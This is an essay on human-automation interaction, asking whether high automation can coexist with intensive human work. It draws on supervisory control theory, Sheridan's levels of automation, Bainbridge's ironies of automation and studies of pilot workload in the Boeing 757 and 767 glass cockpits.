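# Can high automation coexist with intensive human interaction? How people's work moves to higher levels of control

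## What the claim says: automation, interaction and levels of control

Automation is the use of a machine to do all or part of a task that a person did or could do. One view, from research on human factors (how people work with equipment) and human-computer interaction, is that people can stay busy with a highly automated system, but their work moves to a higher level. They steer less and spend their time setting goals, choosing plans, responding to the machine's prompts, checking results and stepping in when something goes wrong. People often assume instead that the more a machine does by itself, the less anyone interacts with it, just as a washing machine needs less attention than a washboard.

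Sheridan and Parasuraman (2005) wrote in *Human-Automation Interaction*: "Automation does not mean humans are replaced; quite the opposite." They had in mind aircraft, nuclear plants, factories and hospitals, where people increasingly had to deal with automated equipment. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes the same change as a shift from direct operator to supervisor. The usual name for this arrangement is supervisory control, in which a person plans the work and instructs, monitors and corrects a machine that makes the fast adjustments itself. Both statements imply that a person remains, but they leave open how much that person has to do, and a supervisor can be overworked or barely alert.

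### Automation, interaction, workload and control

The definition of automation above is close to the one that the textbook chapter *Automation* (Hornbæk, Kristensson and Oulasvirta, 2025) adopts from earlier research. It covers tasks that nobody ever did by hand, as long as somebody conceivably could. The chapter breaks a task into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and the degree of automation is how much of each the machine does. A spell checker that underlines a misspelt word does the analysis and leaves the correction to the writer, while autocorrect does both.

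Interaction is the exchange of commands, questions, answers, approvals and corrections between a person and a machine. It also includes the person's attention to what the machine shows. An operator who watches a display for an hour without typing anything is interacting with the machine, even though a keystroke log would not show it.

Workload can be defined as the demand that a task places on a person's limited attention and mental capacity. Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, compared 68 definitions and concluded that the field still has none that everyone accepts, though many of them compare what the task requires with what the person can give. The international standard ISO 10075-1 separates the two, according to *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention*. It uses "mental stress" for everything that affects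 a person's mind from outside and "mental strain" for the immediate effect on that person, so the same console can strain a novice but leave a veteran comfortable.

Workload cannot be predicted from the amount of automation or the number of buttons someone presses. Displays that predict an aircraft's flight path have lowered pilots' workload, as Hornbæk and colleagues report, while a system that is hard to start or understand raises it. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) cites some studies in which working with automation at first took more mental effort than working without it. Surroundings also affect workload. In an example from Longo and colleagues, pupils in a noisy classroom probably have a higher workload than pupils taught the same lesson in a quiet one.

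Control is the extent to which a person's choices change what happens. Someone can interact with an automated system constantly and still have no control, like a clerk who clicks "approve" on 400 automated payments an hour without reading any of them. Control can also take very little interaction. For example, a dispatcher might change the priority of a fleet of self-driving vans from speed to fuel economy one morning and then go off to do something else. That one input may alter every route the vans take that day.

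### Measuring how intensive interaction is

The clerk and the dispatcher show why one number is not enough to measure interaction. There are at least four possible measures. Inputs per hour is the easiest to collect, because machines log them, but it counts a nudge of a joystick the same as a change of goal. The share of time a person spends attending to the machine includes silent watching, which does not appear in the log. Decisions per hour counts only the inputs that the person considered and could have decided differently. These are hard to identify, since an unread approval and a considered one leave the same record. The fourth measure, how much each input changes, is the hardest to collect.

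Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, offer a way to put a number on it. Take the outcome, Z, to be uncertain. Then suppose that somebody knows everything the machine sensed, inferred and selected; call all of that Y. In their model, whatever uncertainty about Z is still left can come only from the person. The measure is the size of that remainder relative to the whole:

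Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

H is Shannon's entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. The ratio ranges from 0, when the machine's side determines the outcome, to 1, when the outcome is independent of the machine.

Suppose that the clerk's machine marks half of the payments for release and half for holding, and that she confirms or reverses each mark. If she confirms them all, the ratio is 0, whether she clicks four times an hour or 400. If she reverses one in a hundred, spread evenly over both kinds, it is about 0.08, and if she reverses one in ten, it is about 0.47. If she ignores the machine and tosses a coin, it is 1. The ratio therefore measures her influence, not the quality of her judgement, so raising it would not necessarily improve the decisions.

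Douer and Meyer's example is an automated weapon system under two kinds of human oversight. With a person "in the loop", an attack on something the machine has classified as a target goes ahead only if the operator authorises it. With a person "on the loop", it goes ahead unless the operator aborts it. The operator has the final word either way, and the same formula covers both, but the number of inputs differs. If an operator would let 95 of 100 such attacks proceed, she makes 95 inputs when in the loop and five when on the loop. The model assumes a rational operator and leaves out time, so it cannot represent an operator who fails to abort because she was too slow or had stopped looking. Their analysis found that the human share in the outcome is often low even when the design gives the person major functions. That result comes from a model, but in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective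 Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) went on to compute the share from what people actually did.

The ratio counts only what people add to the machine's selections, so it misses the goals they set beforehand. This matters for any claim about higher levels of work. A passenger who tells a driverless car which of eight addresses to go to has determined where the car ends up. Yet the ratio is 0, because anyone who knows the destination the car has selected can predict the outcome. A better measure for goals is Theil's uncertainty coefficient, which Douer and Meyer discuss as a relative of their own measure. Here it is the share of the uncertainty about the outcome that disappears once one knows what the passenger asked for. The coefficient is 1, and if the eight addresses were equally likely, the passenger's single input has removed three bits of uncertainty.

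### Levels of control in driving

An input's level of control is defined by what it determines, and driving is the usual example. The abstract *analysis driving behaviour manoeuvring decision process*, from the Dutch road safety institute SWOV, separates the choice of destination and means of transport, the choice of route, the selection of a manoeuvre such as overtaking, and the operation of the vehicle. These levels are, in short, destination, route, manoeuvre and movement. A turn of the steering wheel determines one movement, and the driver has to follow it with another almost at once. A decision to overtake determines what the car does for some seconds and takes dozens of movements to carry out. A route holds for much longer, and a destination usually holds for the whole trip.

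Much of the literature uses a coarser scheme that goes back to Michon, with three levels called strategic, tactical and operational. *Driving Difficulties and Adaptive Strategies* defines the strategic level as the goal of the trip and the route, which drivers decide before they start driving. Tactical decisions take place within seconds on the road, and the operational level is steering, braking and other immediate reactions. *How Do Drivers Self-Regulate their Secondary Task Engagements?* (2022) gives strategic decisions a timescale of minutes or more. Different authors use the labels differently, so plain descriptions are clearer. Hornbæk and colleagues list four levels of shared control, in which "operational" means keeping a certain distance from another car, while steering belongs to a lower level called "execution".

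Automation in cars has tended to start with the lowest level of control, steering and speed. Once the car takes these over, drivers supervise the system instead of acting themselves, according to *Model-based estimation of the state of vehicle automation*. With more automation, in the scheme of *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021), the machine handles both movements and manoeuvres, while the person still determines the overall plan of the trip, directly or by giving the automation its objectives.

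*Towards a Joint Understanding of Remote Operation for Vehicles* (2026) distinguishes remote driving, in which a person drives the vehicle from a distance, from remote assistance, in which the vehicle's own automation drives and a person helps. The two differ in what passes between person and vehicle, so the level of an input cannot be judged from the person's equipment or the design of the workplace. Remote driving requires sustained monitoring, so here a low level of control takes up a large share of the person's attention.

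### Parking a car

In *Intervention User Interfaces*, Schmidt and Herrmann (2017) compare three ways of parking. A driver who parks by hand assesses the situation every 100 to 500 milliseconds and controls or corrects steering, acceleration and braking. With parking assistance, she only chooses a spot and activates the procedure. With an autonomous car, she gets out and the car finds a spot by itself.

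Suppose the manoeuvre takes 30 seconds. The driver makes 60 corrections if she makes one every 500 milliseconds, and 300 if she makes one every 100 milliseconds. While she is parking, that is a rate of 7,200 to 36,000 an hour. Assistance cuts the count by a factor of 30 to 150.

| | By hand | With parking assistance | Autonomous car, driver gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs in 30 seconds | 60 to 300 | 2 | 0 |
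| Share of time attending | all of it | from a moment to all of it | none |
| Choices of parking spot | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| What the inputs fix | movements | the spot and the start of the manoeuvre | nothing |

A driver who parks by hand both chooses the spot and makes the corrections, though the choice is easy to overlook. Parking assistance takes over the corrections but leaves her the choice, so she keeps nearly all her say over where the car ends up. An autonomous car takes over the choice as well. The driver's attention need not fall as the machine takes over more of the work. Hornbæk and colleagues describe semi-automatic parallel parking in which the machine controls speed and steering while the driver keeps some ability to brake. A driver in that position has good reason to watch for the whole 30 seconds. If she does, she gives the car her full attention while making only two inputs.

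Schmidt and Herrmann use "granularity of control" to mean the number of actions a person needs to get the desired effect. In their example, interaction becomes coarser and rarer at each step, which they think is right. They argue that watching an automatic system for hours is hard, and that staying involved is pointless while the system does what the user expects. They want to preserve the chance of intervention, an unplanned action by the user that diverts a running automated process, usually for a limited time. In an autonomous car, this could be a stop at a coffee shop, a detour to collect someone, or a change of priority from speed to fuel economy. These interventions are at different levels of control, but all are exceptions by definition, and one of Schmidt and Herrmann's design principles is to keep the attention required to a minimum.

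### What could keep interaction intensive

Taken alone, the parking example supports the ordinary assumption that more automation means less interaction. When a person's input moves to a higher level, each input accomplishes more, and there are long gaps between inputs. Supporting the opposing view requires a further reason why more interaction would fill those gaps.

Interaction might stay intensive if each person controls more machines. Schmidt and Herrmann note that fine-grained control becomes unworkable once people live among many devices, so only coarse control makes large numbers possible. But adding machines cannot restore the old rate of inputs. To match even the slower hand-parking driver, an attendant would have to choose spots for 30 assisted cars and start them all within the same half minute. If choosing a spot and checking the result takes ten seconds per car, three cars fill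 that time. Intensive interaction at a higher level therefore has to mean spending a large share of time attending to the machines, or making many decisions per hour, because raw input counts are misleading when comparing levels.

Automation may also lead to more interaction by letting people delegate more ambitious tasks. Someone who no longer parks may hand over a whole errand, which has more to specify. But a bigger task doesn't always need more interaction. It does when the task or the person's wishes are unusual. Schmidt and Herrmann imagine someone's first trip from the Bay Area to a campground in Yosemite. The trip is new to the passenger, but the car can draw on a thousand similar trips by other people and even supply a packing list, so the passenger has to specify only the wishes that differ from theirs.

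Handling exceptions could also keep people occupied. Interventions typically arise from needs the system could not foresee, and a designer who automates everything possible leaves people with whatever was hard or expensive to automate, as Hornbæk and colleagues point out. The remaining work is harder on average, but there may be very little of it. An improvement to the machine that removes the exceptions also removes this work.

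The remaining kind of interaction is review, which grows with the machine's output unless someone automates the checking too. The clerk with her 400 approvals is an example. Reviewers can make a lot of inputs per hour while having no control, so evidence that people review a great deal is weak evidence that they govern the result.

### Three versions of the claim

The claim that high automation and intensive interaction go together may mean any of three things, each requiring different evidence. The weakest version is that the two can coexist. One well-documented system is enough to establish this, provided that the machine does most of the task and that people spend most of their time attending to it or making decisions, and continue to do so after the first week.

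The next version of the claim is that high automation usually coexists with intensive human interaction. No single case can show this, and the cases chosen for study are a biased sample. Researchers study cockpits and control rooms because people still work there, but hardly anyone now studies the workload of jobs that automation has largely eliminated, such as lift attendant.

The strongest version of the claim is that coexistence is desirable, but it is easy to confuse interaction with control here. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) summarises Shneiderman's proposal that designers should often seek high automation and high human control together. That proposal concerns control, and the dispatcher had plenty of control with one input a day. Whether people should also interact intensively is a separate question, which depends on whether those who interact more notice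 failures sooner and take over better than those who interact less, and on how much the interaction adds to their workload.

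## 1951–1983: The operator becomes a supervisor

Around 1950, American aviation authorities were planning a new air traffic control system and wanted advice on which jobs should go to people and which to machines. Ten psychologists led by Paul Fitts answered with two lists in *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Frick and colleagues, 1951). Researchers were still citing the lists 60 years later.

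They wrote that people were better at detecting faint light and sound, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, reasoning inductively (from particular cases to a general principle) and exercising judgement. The machines of the day were better at responding quickly and with great force, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, calculating, and doing many things at once. For instance, a person could spot a black wire a sixteenth of an inch thick against a clear sky from a quarter of a mile away, but could work on only one hard problem at a time.

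De Winter and Dodou (2011) write in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* that, taken literally, the lists amount to a rule to automate whatever machines do better and give everything else to people. Under that rule, each function belongs entirely to either a machine or a person, so each step of automation makes the person's job smaller. Jordan, an early critic, objected in 1963 that people and machines complement each other and that comparing them item by item misses this. Fitts himself had written a year earlier that he "fell into the trap of trying to make a list".

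The 1951 report was more careful than the rule. Fitts and colleagues described four systems: a fully automatic one, an automatic one with human monitors, a largely automatic one in which people routinely perform certain critical functions, and one in which people do most of the critical work using better displays and computers. They warned against relying on human monitors, because people with little to do get bored and inattentive, and a controller who has stopped following the traffic cannot make intelligent decisions in an emergency. They preferred to have machines monitor people, for example by preventing a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Railways already worked roughly this way, with people moving the traffic and automatic equipment guarding against collisions.

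They also recommended that human tasks "should provide activity", and they expected people to have "intensive duties" in air traffic control for a good many years. Their evidence was limited to Mackworth's laboratory studies of vigilance and what they called informed opinion, and they listed the claim that people monitor badly as a hypothesis to test in places such as power plants and military lookout posts. But they clearly regarded activity as something designers had to provide, and nothing in their argument implies that automation creates it.

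### The ten-level scale

By the 1970s a person and a computer could share a single task, instead of one of them doing all of it. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied one such case in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. A teleoperator is a machine with sensors, and often an arm, that a person controls from a distance. The teleoperators in this study were for searching for, recovering and handling objects underwater. Sheridan and Verplank proposed ten levels of automation. According to the book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

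Their original table ran to three pages, and later authors usually print a condensed form. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) adapts its version from a 1992 book by Sheridan. At level 1 the operator "must do it all". The computer offers a complete set of actions at level 2, a few at level 3 and just one at level 4. At level 5 it "executes that suggestion if the operator approves", and at level 6 the operator has "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". At levels 7 to 9 the computer acts first and then informs the operator, always at level 7, on request at level 8 and only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it "acts autonomously, ignoring the operator".

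Moving from level 5 to level 6 is the same as moving from "in the loop" to "on the loop" in Douer and Meyer's weapon example. In that example, an operator who lets most attacks proceed has to make far fewer inputs after the move.

Each step up the scale gives the machine more to do and the person less, so this single number can't show that both are doing a lot. This is because the scale covers one decision at a time and leaves out how often decisions come up, who set the goal and how much work it takes to check a suggestion. An operator at level 5 might approve one suggestion a day or one every ten seconds. Operators can also change levels in the middle of a job. Hawley and colleagues give the example of a Patriot air defence operator who switches from semi-automatic to automatic mode to engage a ballistic missile.

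Even for a single decision, a higher level does not always mean less work for the person. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge cites a study by Ephrath in which operators performed worse with computer assistance, because they made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to their workload.

### What a supervisor does

Hawley and colleagues trace Sheridan's idea of supervisory control to a problem with spacecraft. Signals to and from a distant spacecraft can take minutes or hours, so nobody on the ground can steer it in real time. Suppose an operator sees the effect of a command ten minutes after sending it, and a robot arm needs 60 corrections to pick up a rock. The job would take ten hours if she waited to see the effect of each correction, but only a little over ten minutes if she sent one instruction and an onboard computer made the corrections.

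Sheridan's solution was to divide the control decisions between the people on the ground and the computers on board. In the general version, one computer takes the operator's commands and advises her, and a second computer directs the machine. She normally interacts only with the first.

Brooks and Sheridan's *Experimental Evaluation of the Concept of Supervisory Manipulation* describes a supervisory teleoperator system called SUPERMAN. The operator handled the unpredictable parts of a task and supervised the machine as it performed the well-defined subtasks. One example program took a nut off a bolt and put it in a box. To write it, the operator placed the arm on the nut, recorded the position with a button and entered commands to grip, turn by 180 degrees and pull. If the arm met more than a set resistance when it pulled, the nut was still on the bolt, so the arm went back and turned it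 again. After saving the program, the operator could place the arm on any nut and start the program with one button.

Sheridan's later books divide the supervisor's work into five roles. Planning means choosing a goal and a strategy, such as which nuts to remove and in what order. Teaching means giving the computer instructions, which a SUPERMAN operator did by recording positions and entering commands. Monitoring means dividing attention among the displays to check that the work is going as intended. Intervening means giving new instructions or taking direct control when it is not. A SUPERMAN operator could do so by pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button. Learning means using experience to understand the process better, so that the supervisor can predict what it will do in new situations. A summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society (HFES) adds diagnosis between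 monitoring and intervening. Researchers have since revised the list for software agents.

Sheridan arranged the roles in three nested loops. The inner loop runs from monitoring back to itself, because an odd reading makes the supervisor check another. The middle loop runs from intervening back to teaching, since a supervisor who has stopped the arm usually has to tell it what to do next. The outer loop runs from learning back to planning, because the supervisor uses what happened on one job to plan the next.

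The scheme lists these kinds of work but doesn't specify how much of each there is. If the nut comes off every time, the operator teaches the arm once and then only presses a button and watches, but if every bolt is rusted differently, she has to teach it again every few minutes. Such variety was a reason to keep people involved in undersea work, where many tasks differed each time and fixed automation could not do them. Researchers working on undersea machines in the late 1970s expected the need for good interaction between people and computers to grow, because computers would take over some human functions and put greater demands on others. This was a forecast, made without measurements, and it depends on the tasks varying, so a factory that removes the same nut 1,000 times a day has no such reason to keep its operators busy.

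### Control loops in an aircraft

A control loop consists of comparing what is happening with what should be happening, making a correction and checking again. Whoever or whatever does this closes the loop. Complicated machines have loops inside loops, and each outer loop sets the target for the one inside it. In an aircraft, the mission determines the route, the route determines the heading, and the heading determines how the control surfaces on the wings and tail move. The table gives rough, illustrative figures for a two-hour flight.

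| Loop | Time between corrections | Corrections in two hours | What can close it instead of the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control surfaces | 1 second | 7,200 | an autopilot that keeps the aircraft level |
| Heading | 30 seconds | 240 | an autopilot that holds a heading |
| Route | 10 minutes | 12 | a computer that follows a stored route |
| Mission | the whole flight | 1 | nothing in this example |

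A pilot who flies by hand closes all four loops. With an autopilot that holds a heading, the pilot still closes the route and mission loops and makes 13 corrections instead of 7,453. With a computer that also follows the route, the pilot closes only the mission loop. These loops divide up the control of the aircraft, while Sheridan's describe what a supervisor does at whichever level she works.

Automation tends to start with the innermost loop because machines respond faster than people. Even under ideal conditions, a person needs more than a tenth of a second to start moving a control in response to a signal, and usually longer. Fitts and colleagues cite an experiment by Milton and others, who blindfolded pilots in flight, disoriented them, and then let them see either their instruments or the ground. On average, the pilots took 1.55 seconds to begin levelling the aircraft when they saw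 the instruments and 1.35 seconds when they saw the ground.

That delay matters most when the automation fails, which can send supervisors who usually work at the higher levels straight back to the lowest. In the example, a pilot responsible only for the mission would have to go from making one decision per flight to making one correction per second, after more than a second in which nobody was flying the aircraft.

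### Skills, rules and knowledge

Jens Rasmussen, a researcher at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, distinguished three kinds of behaviour at work by the thinking each requires. Skill-based behaviour runs smoothly and without conscious control once the person has decided to act, as when a chemical plant operator eases a valve open to bring a tank to a new level. In rule-based behaviour, the person consciously follows a stored rule, such as opening the relief valve when the pressure alarm sounds. Knowledge-based behaviour is needed when no rule applies. If the pressure keeps rising with the relief valve open, and no procedure covers that, the operator has to work out what is happening and what to do about it. With practice, rule-based behaviour can become skill-based, so a veteran may do automatically what a trainee does by following a rule.

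Routine work is the easiest to automate. A computer with the right sensors can make the fast corrections that a skilled operator makes by hand, and a rule is easy to turn into a program. Knowledge-based work has no rule for a programmer to copy, so Hawley and colleagues leave it to the operator and divide the rule-based work between person and machine. They rely on a 1997 judgement that automated planning, decision-making and creative thinking were still rare. That was true of the machines of the time, but Rasmussen's scheme doesn't rule out a machine that reasons without a stored rule.

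De Winter and Dodou credit Sheridan and Verplank with the similar observation that engineers automate the tasks with the lowest entropy and leave people those with the highest. Entropy is the measure of uncertainty used in the previous section's responsibility ratio. Suppose an operator makes 103 decisions in a shift. In 100 of them, the usual response is right 99 per cent of the time, and a single alternative is right otherwise. Each of these has an entropy of 0.08 bits, for a total of about eight bits. In the other three, eight responses are equally likely to be right, so each has an entropy of three bits, for a total of nine. A machine that takes over the 100 routine decisions removes 97 per cent of the operator's decisions but less than half of the uncertainty, because the rest is in the three decisions that remain.

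Three hard decisions might still fill a shift if each took hours. If they come up without warning and must be made within a minute, the operator's ability to make them depends partly on what she has been doing the rest of the time.

### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge wrote about the person left in charge of an automated industrial process. She begins with a designer who considers operators unreliable and inefficient and tries to eliminate them. The designer automates whatever he can think how to automate and leaves the operators the rest, which may be an arbitrary collection of tasks. They generally have to monitor the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, take over or call someone more experienced.

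Taking over from automation requires manual skill. Experienced operators move a process to a new level smoothly with very few actions, while inexperienced operators make the output swing back and forth around the target. Bainbridge argues that physical skills deteriorate without use, so an expert who has spent a long time watching automation may have become inexperienced again. Such an operator has to wait to see what each action does and cannot easily tell whether a strange response comes from a fault in the plant or from a clumsy correction. Clumsy corrections also create extra work, because the operator has to make up for them. Something is probably already wrong with the process when an operator has to take over, so the operator needs more skill and less work than usual.

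It also requires operators to know how the plant behaves in general and what it is doing now. People retrieve the general knowledge efficiently only if they use it often. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who has to take over an automated plant quickly has no time for that and must decide on minimal information.

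Bainbridge cites Mackworth's vigilance studies for the claim that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm itself fails. Making operators keep a log does not solve the problem either, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, because the plant uses the computer to decide faster and take more into account than a person can. They can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable.

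She concludes from these points that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training, and she calls this perhaps the final irony. She suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator where that isn't feasible. A simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so the training has to teach general problem-solving strategies.

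The evidence that operators lose skill is weaker than the rest of the argument might suggest. The studies of smooth and swinging output compare experienced operators with inexperienced ones, but showing that skill deteriorates would require following the same people before and after years of monitoring. Later experiments directly tested how well people take over. As de Winter and Dodou point out, Fitts and colleagues had warned as early as 1951 that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose some skill in flying by hand.

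### Whether supervisors are busy or only necessary

Bainbridge suggests that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may be. That contribution can still be very rare. When operators lack the skill to take over, she considers the job one of the worst types, "very boring but very responsible." She knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift because the operators would otherwise switch the process to manual. They presumably wanted practice or something to do.

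This operator interacts intensively by one measure, because the job consists of paying attention for the whole shift. Yet if Mackworth's half-hour limit applies, nobody can do that job as described, and the number of decisions per hour may be close to zero. Bainbridge's argument is therefore good evidence that people remain necessary, but it also suggests that they do not stay busy. The "intensive duties" that Fitts and colleagues forecast do not settle whether they do, because the forecast was for air traffic control in general and was not tied to a high degree of automation.

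Bainbridge notes that operators do stay in practice if alarms are frequent throughout the day, because their normal work then gives them plenty of experience of controlling the process and thinking about it. But frequent alarms mean that operators often have to step in for the automation, and engineers will try to fix that.

Bainbridge summarises a preliminary study by Ekkers and colleagues (1979), who compared the characteristics of control systems with how operators felt. A rich pattern of activities and an easily controlled process were both associated with a strong feeling of achievement. Fast-moving processes and frequent actions that operators could not make directly on the interface were both associated with high stress and poor health. These are correlations, but they suggest that the kind of interaction matters to operators at least as much as the amount.

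Two other studies that she cites come closer to showing people's work moving to a higher level. Johannsen and Rouse (1981) found that pilots using an autopilot reported more planning when the aircraft itself had an emergency, and suggested that the autopilot had freed them to think about other things. In abnormal environmental conditions the pilots reported planning in less depth, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with the conditions. The autopilot therefore seems to have moved their work to a higher level only in the aircraft emergencies. Sinaiko (1972) studied people who shared the job of making assignments with a computer. They were willing to let the computer make most of the assignments when loads were light, but stepped in and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy, so they interacted with it most when a designer would want it to relieve them.

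## 1980s–1990s: Airliner cockpits, where workload moved instead of disappearing

The Los Angeles Times (1985) described a Boeing 767 flight to Los Angeles on which computers took control during the climb and were to fly the aircraft for the next five hours, down to the landing. The 767 and the smaller 757 were among the first airliners with a "glass cockpit", in which computer screens replaced most of the dials. Their cockpits are almost identical, so findings about one usually apply to the other.

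The flight management computer was behind those five hours. It stores a route and guides the aircraft along it. Simpler autopilots could hold a heading or an altitude, but a pilot had to choose each new one. Hutchins, Holder and Hayward explain in *Pilot Attitudes Toward Automation* that the 757's computer can guide the aircraft from shortly after take-off until it is rolling along the runway at its destination. It therefore closes the route loop as well as the heading loop, leaving the pilots to manage the mission.

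Cockpit automation still leaves pilots a good deal to do. They type the route and its altitude limits into the computer before departure and amend them when air traffic control changes the plan. They also select modes, which are settings that determine what the automation does, such as holding an altitude or descending at a fixed rate. Hutchins and colleagues call this "mode management". It includes understanding what each mode does, deciding when to engage it and anticipating when the system will switch modes on its own.

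The computer also takes over some of the pilots' judgements. In an example from the Flight Safety Foundation, an aircraft cruising at 39,000 feet has to descend 23,000 feet to meet the altitude limits at two points on its route. At an angle of three degrees, this takes about 72 nautical miles. The computer's vertical navigation function can work out where to begin the descent, but the crew still has to enter the limits correctly and check that the descent starts when it should.

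Earl Wiener, a human factors researcher at the University of Miami, studied the change for NASA. He concluded in *Human Factors of the High Technology Cockpit* that the new cockpits required less physical work, the kind an observer can see, but a lot of planning, monitoring and choosing between alternatives. He wrote that total workload "may be increased or decreased".

### Wiener's surveys

Wiener's main evidence came from a three-year study of Boeing 757 crews at two US airlines, reported in *Human factors of advanced technology (glass cockpit) transport aircraft* (Wiener, 1989). The pilots rated their agreement with 36 statements on a five-point scale. By the second round of questionnaires, they had flown the 757 for a median of 1,100 hours, so most were no longer beginners.

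More than 90 per cent of the pilots considered the new displays a big step forward. About half agreed that "Automation does not reduce total workload since there is more to monitor now." According to Hutchins and colleagues, the answers to this statement formed two nearly equal peaks, one on each side of neutral. An average would have made the pilots appear to have no strong view, when many held strong and opposing ones.

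Roscoe (1992), in *Workload in the Glass Cockpit*, objects that the statement was leading. It also combined a claim with a reason, so a pilot who thought there was more to monitor but less to do overall had no good way to answer. Roscoe was a medical consultant to Britannia Airways, a British airline that flew the 757 and the 767. He doubted that training or procedures could explain why its pilots disagreed so much with Wiener's.

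In 1998, Hutchins and colleagues put 15 of Wiener's statements to pilots at another large US airline. They sent out 2,909 questionnaires and got 562 usable ones back. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), the workload statement averaged 2.69, so these pilots leaned towards thinking that automation did reduce their workload. The responses still had two peaks, though less pronounced ones. Agreement with the statement fell with hours in automated aircraft but rose with total flying hours. Experience may therefore explain part of the split, with veterans of older aircraft finding the new work more of a burden.

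Yet the 1998 pilots were more likely than Wiener's to agree that setting up and managing the automation took longer than flying by hand would have. Hutchins and colleagues suggest that company policy may have differed, or that denser air traffic required more reprogramming in flight. If traffic was the reason, conditions outside the aircraft added to the pilots' work while the degree of automation stayed the same.

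### Workload in flight

Workload ratings made on the day are better evidence than opinions given months later, and Britannia began collecting them in 1984. It followed 12 pilots in the older Boeing 737-200 and again in the 767, after they had converted and gained some experience. The pilots rated their workload on a ten-point scale, an observer in the cockpit rated it too, and a recorder tracked their heart rates. Roscoe reports that over 73 flights, workload was almost always noticeably lower in the 767. Automatic landings averaged less than 2.5 on the scale and hand-flown approaches about 3.5.

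These results are stronger evidence than the surveys because most of the measurements came from take-offs, climbs, approaches and landings, when pilots are busiest. But the sample was small, the flights were routine, and Roscoe considered the data insufficient for firm conclusions. Many older airliners had carried a flight engineer, and one aim of the new wide-body cockpits was to eliminate that position. Because the Britannia study compared two aircraft that both had two-person crews, it could not measure how much of the engineer's work passed to the pilots.

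They do show some work passing from one pilot to the other. Airline crews divide the job between a pilot who flies and a colleague who handles the radio and changes settings. During a hand-flown departure in the 767, the pilot flying followed cues on a display and had an easier time than in the 737, but the colleague had to keep making selections to produce those cues. Simulated emergencies had a similar effect. After an engine fire on take-off, the pilots flying gave overall ratings of 3.5 to 5.5, and their colleagues 4 to 5.5. Peak ratings reached 5.5 for the pilots flying and 6.5 for their colleagues. Roscoe suggests that a captain might choose to take the controls in an emergency, because the pilot flying has more time to make decisions.

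Of 37 Britannia pilots interviewed after at least a year on the 767, 32 said that their workload had at first often been higher than in the 737, especially just before and during departure. After about six months this was unusual. Sherry, Polson and Feary (2001) write in *Five Common Design Errors and How to Avoid Them* that how efficiently pilots use cockpit automation depends on how many sequences of actions they have to memorise, which could explain the higher workload at first.

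### Clumsy automation

Wiener called the most troublesome pattern "clumsy automation". It reduces work when little is happening and adds work when a lot is. The standard example is a late change of runway, and the Honourable Company of Air Pilots' *The Future Flight Deck* uses it to show how a flight management system can increase workload. The crew has planned and programmed an approach to one runway, but during the descent a controller assigns another. The crew then has to find the new approach in the computer, enter it, check that the resulting route matches the controller's instructions and correct the altitude limits while the aircraft keeps descending.

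A hypothetical flight shows how this can happen while the total workload falls. Suppose the cruise lasts 100 minutes and the descent 20. Without a flight management computer, the crew is busy for half of the cruise and 80 per cent of the descent, a total of 66 minutes. With the computer, the crew is busy for only a tenth of the cruise, but a runway change adds four minutes of programming to the descent. The total drops to 30 minutes, but the crew is now busy for the entire descent and has no time to handle a second change or correct a mistake.

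*Transition to Glass* (Wiener, Chute and Moses, 1999) reproduces a confidential report from a pilot in training. A controller had told the crew to cross a point at 24,000 feet. While discussing how best to enter this in the computer, the pilot started down and accidentally set the aircraft to level off at 10,000 feet. Both pilots then concentrated on the programming. When the controller asked for their altitude, they looked up and saw that they were passing 22,000 feet. They levelled off at 21,000 feet, 3,000 feet too low, but no other aircraft was in the way.

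Crews can usually avoid such trouble by dropping to a lower level of control. They can dial in a heading and an altitude, or fly by hand, and program the computer later. But then they lose the computer's help when it would be most useful. Wiener found that air traffic control limited how fully 757 crews could use the aircraft's features, particularly vertical navigation, and that pilots spent less time looking out of the window near airports.

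This part of the cockpit evidence supports the claim that intensive interaction can accompany high automation, at least for some minutes of a flight. It gives little reason to want more such interaction, because the pilots in the report were fully occupied with a higher-level task and neither was watching the altitude while they worked on it.

### How mode errors arise

A mode error occurs when a person gives a machine an input that would be right in a different mode, such as typing a password with caps lock on. An aircraft offers more opportunities for this error, because one knob may set different quantities in different modes and the automation changes some modes without a command. A pilot can forget an earlier selection, or remember it correctly but be wrong about the current mode because the automation has since changed it.

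Nadine Sarter and David Woods used observation and experiments to document pilots' failures to understand these modes. The survey by Hutchins and colleagues shows that uncertainty was still common in 1998. Pilots mostly agreed that they always knew which mode the autopilot was in (3.72 out of 5), but they also tended to agree that things about the aircraft still surprised them (3.37). Those who agreed with one of these statements tended to disagree with the other, and this pattern was clearer than for any other pair of statements in the survey.

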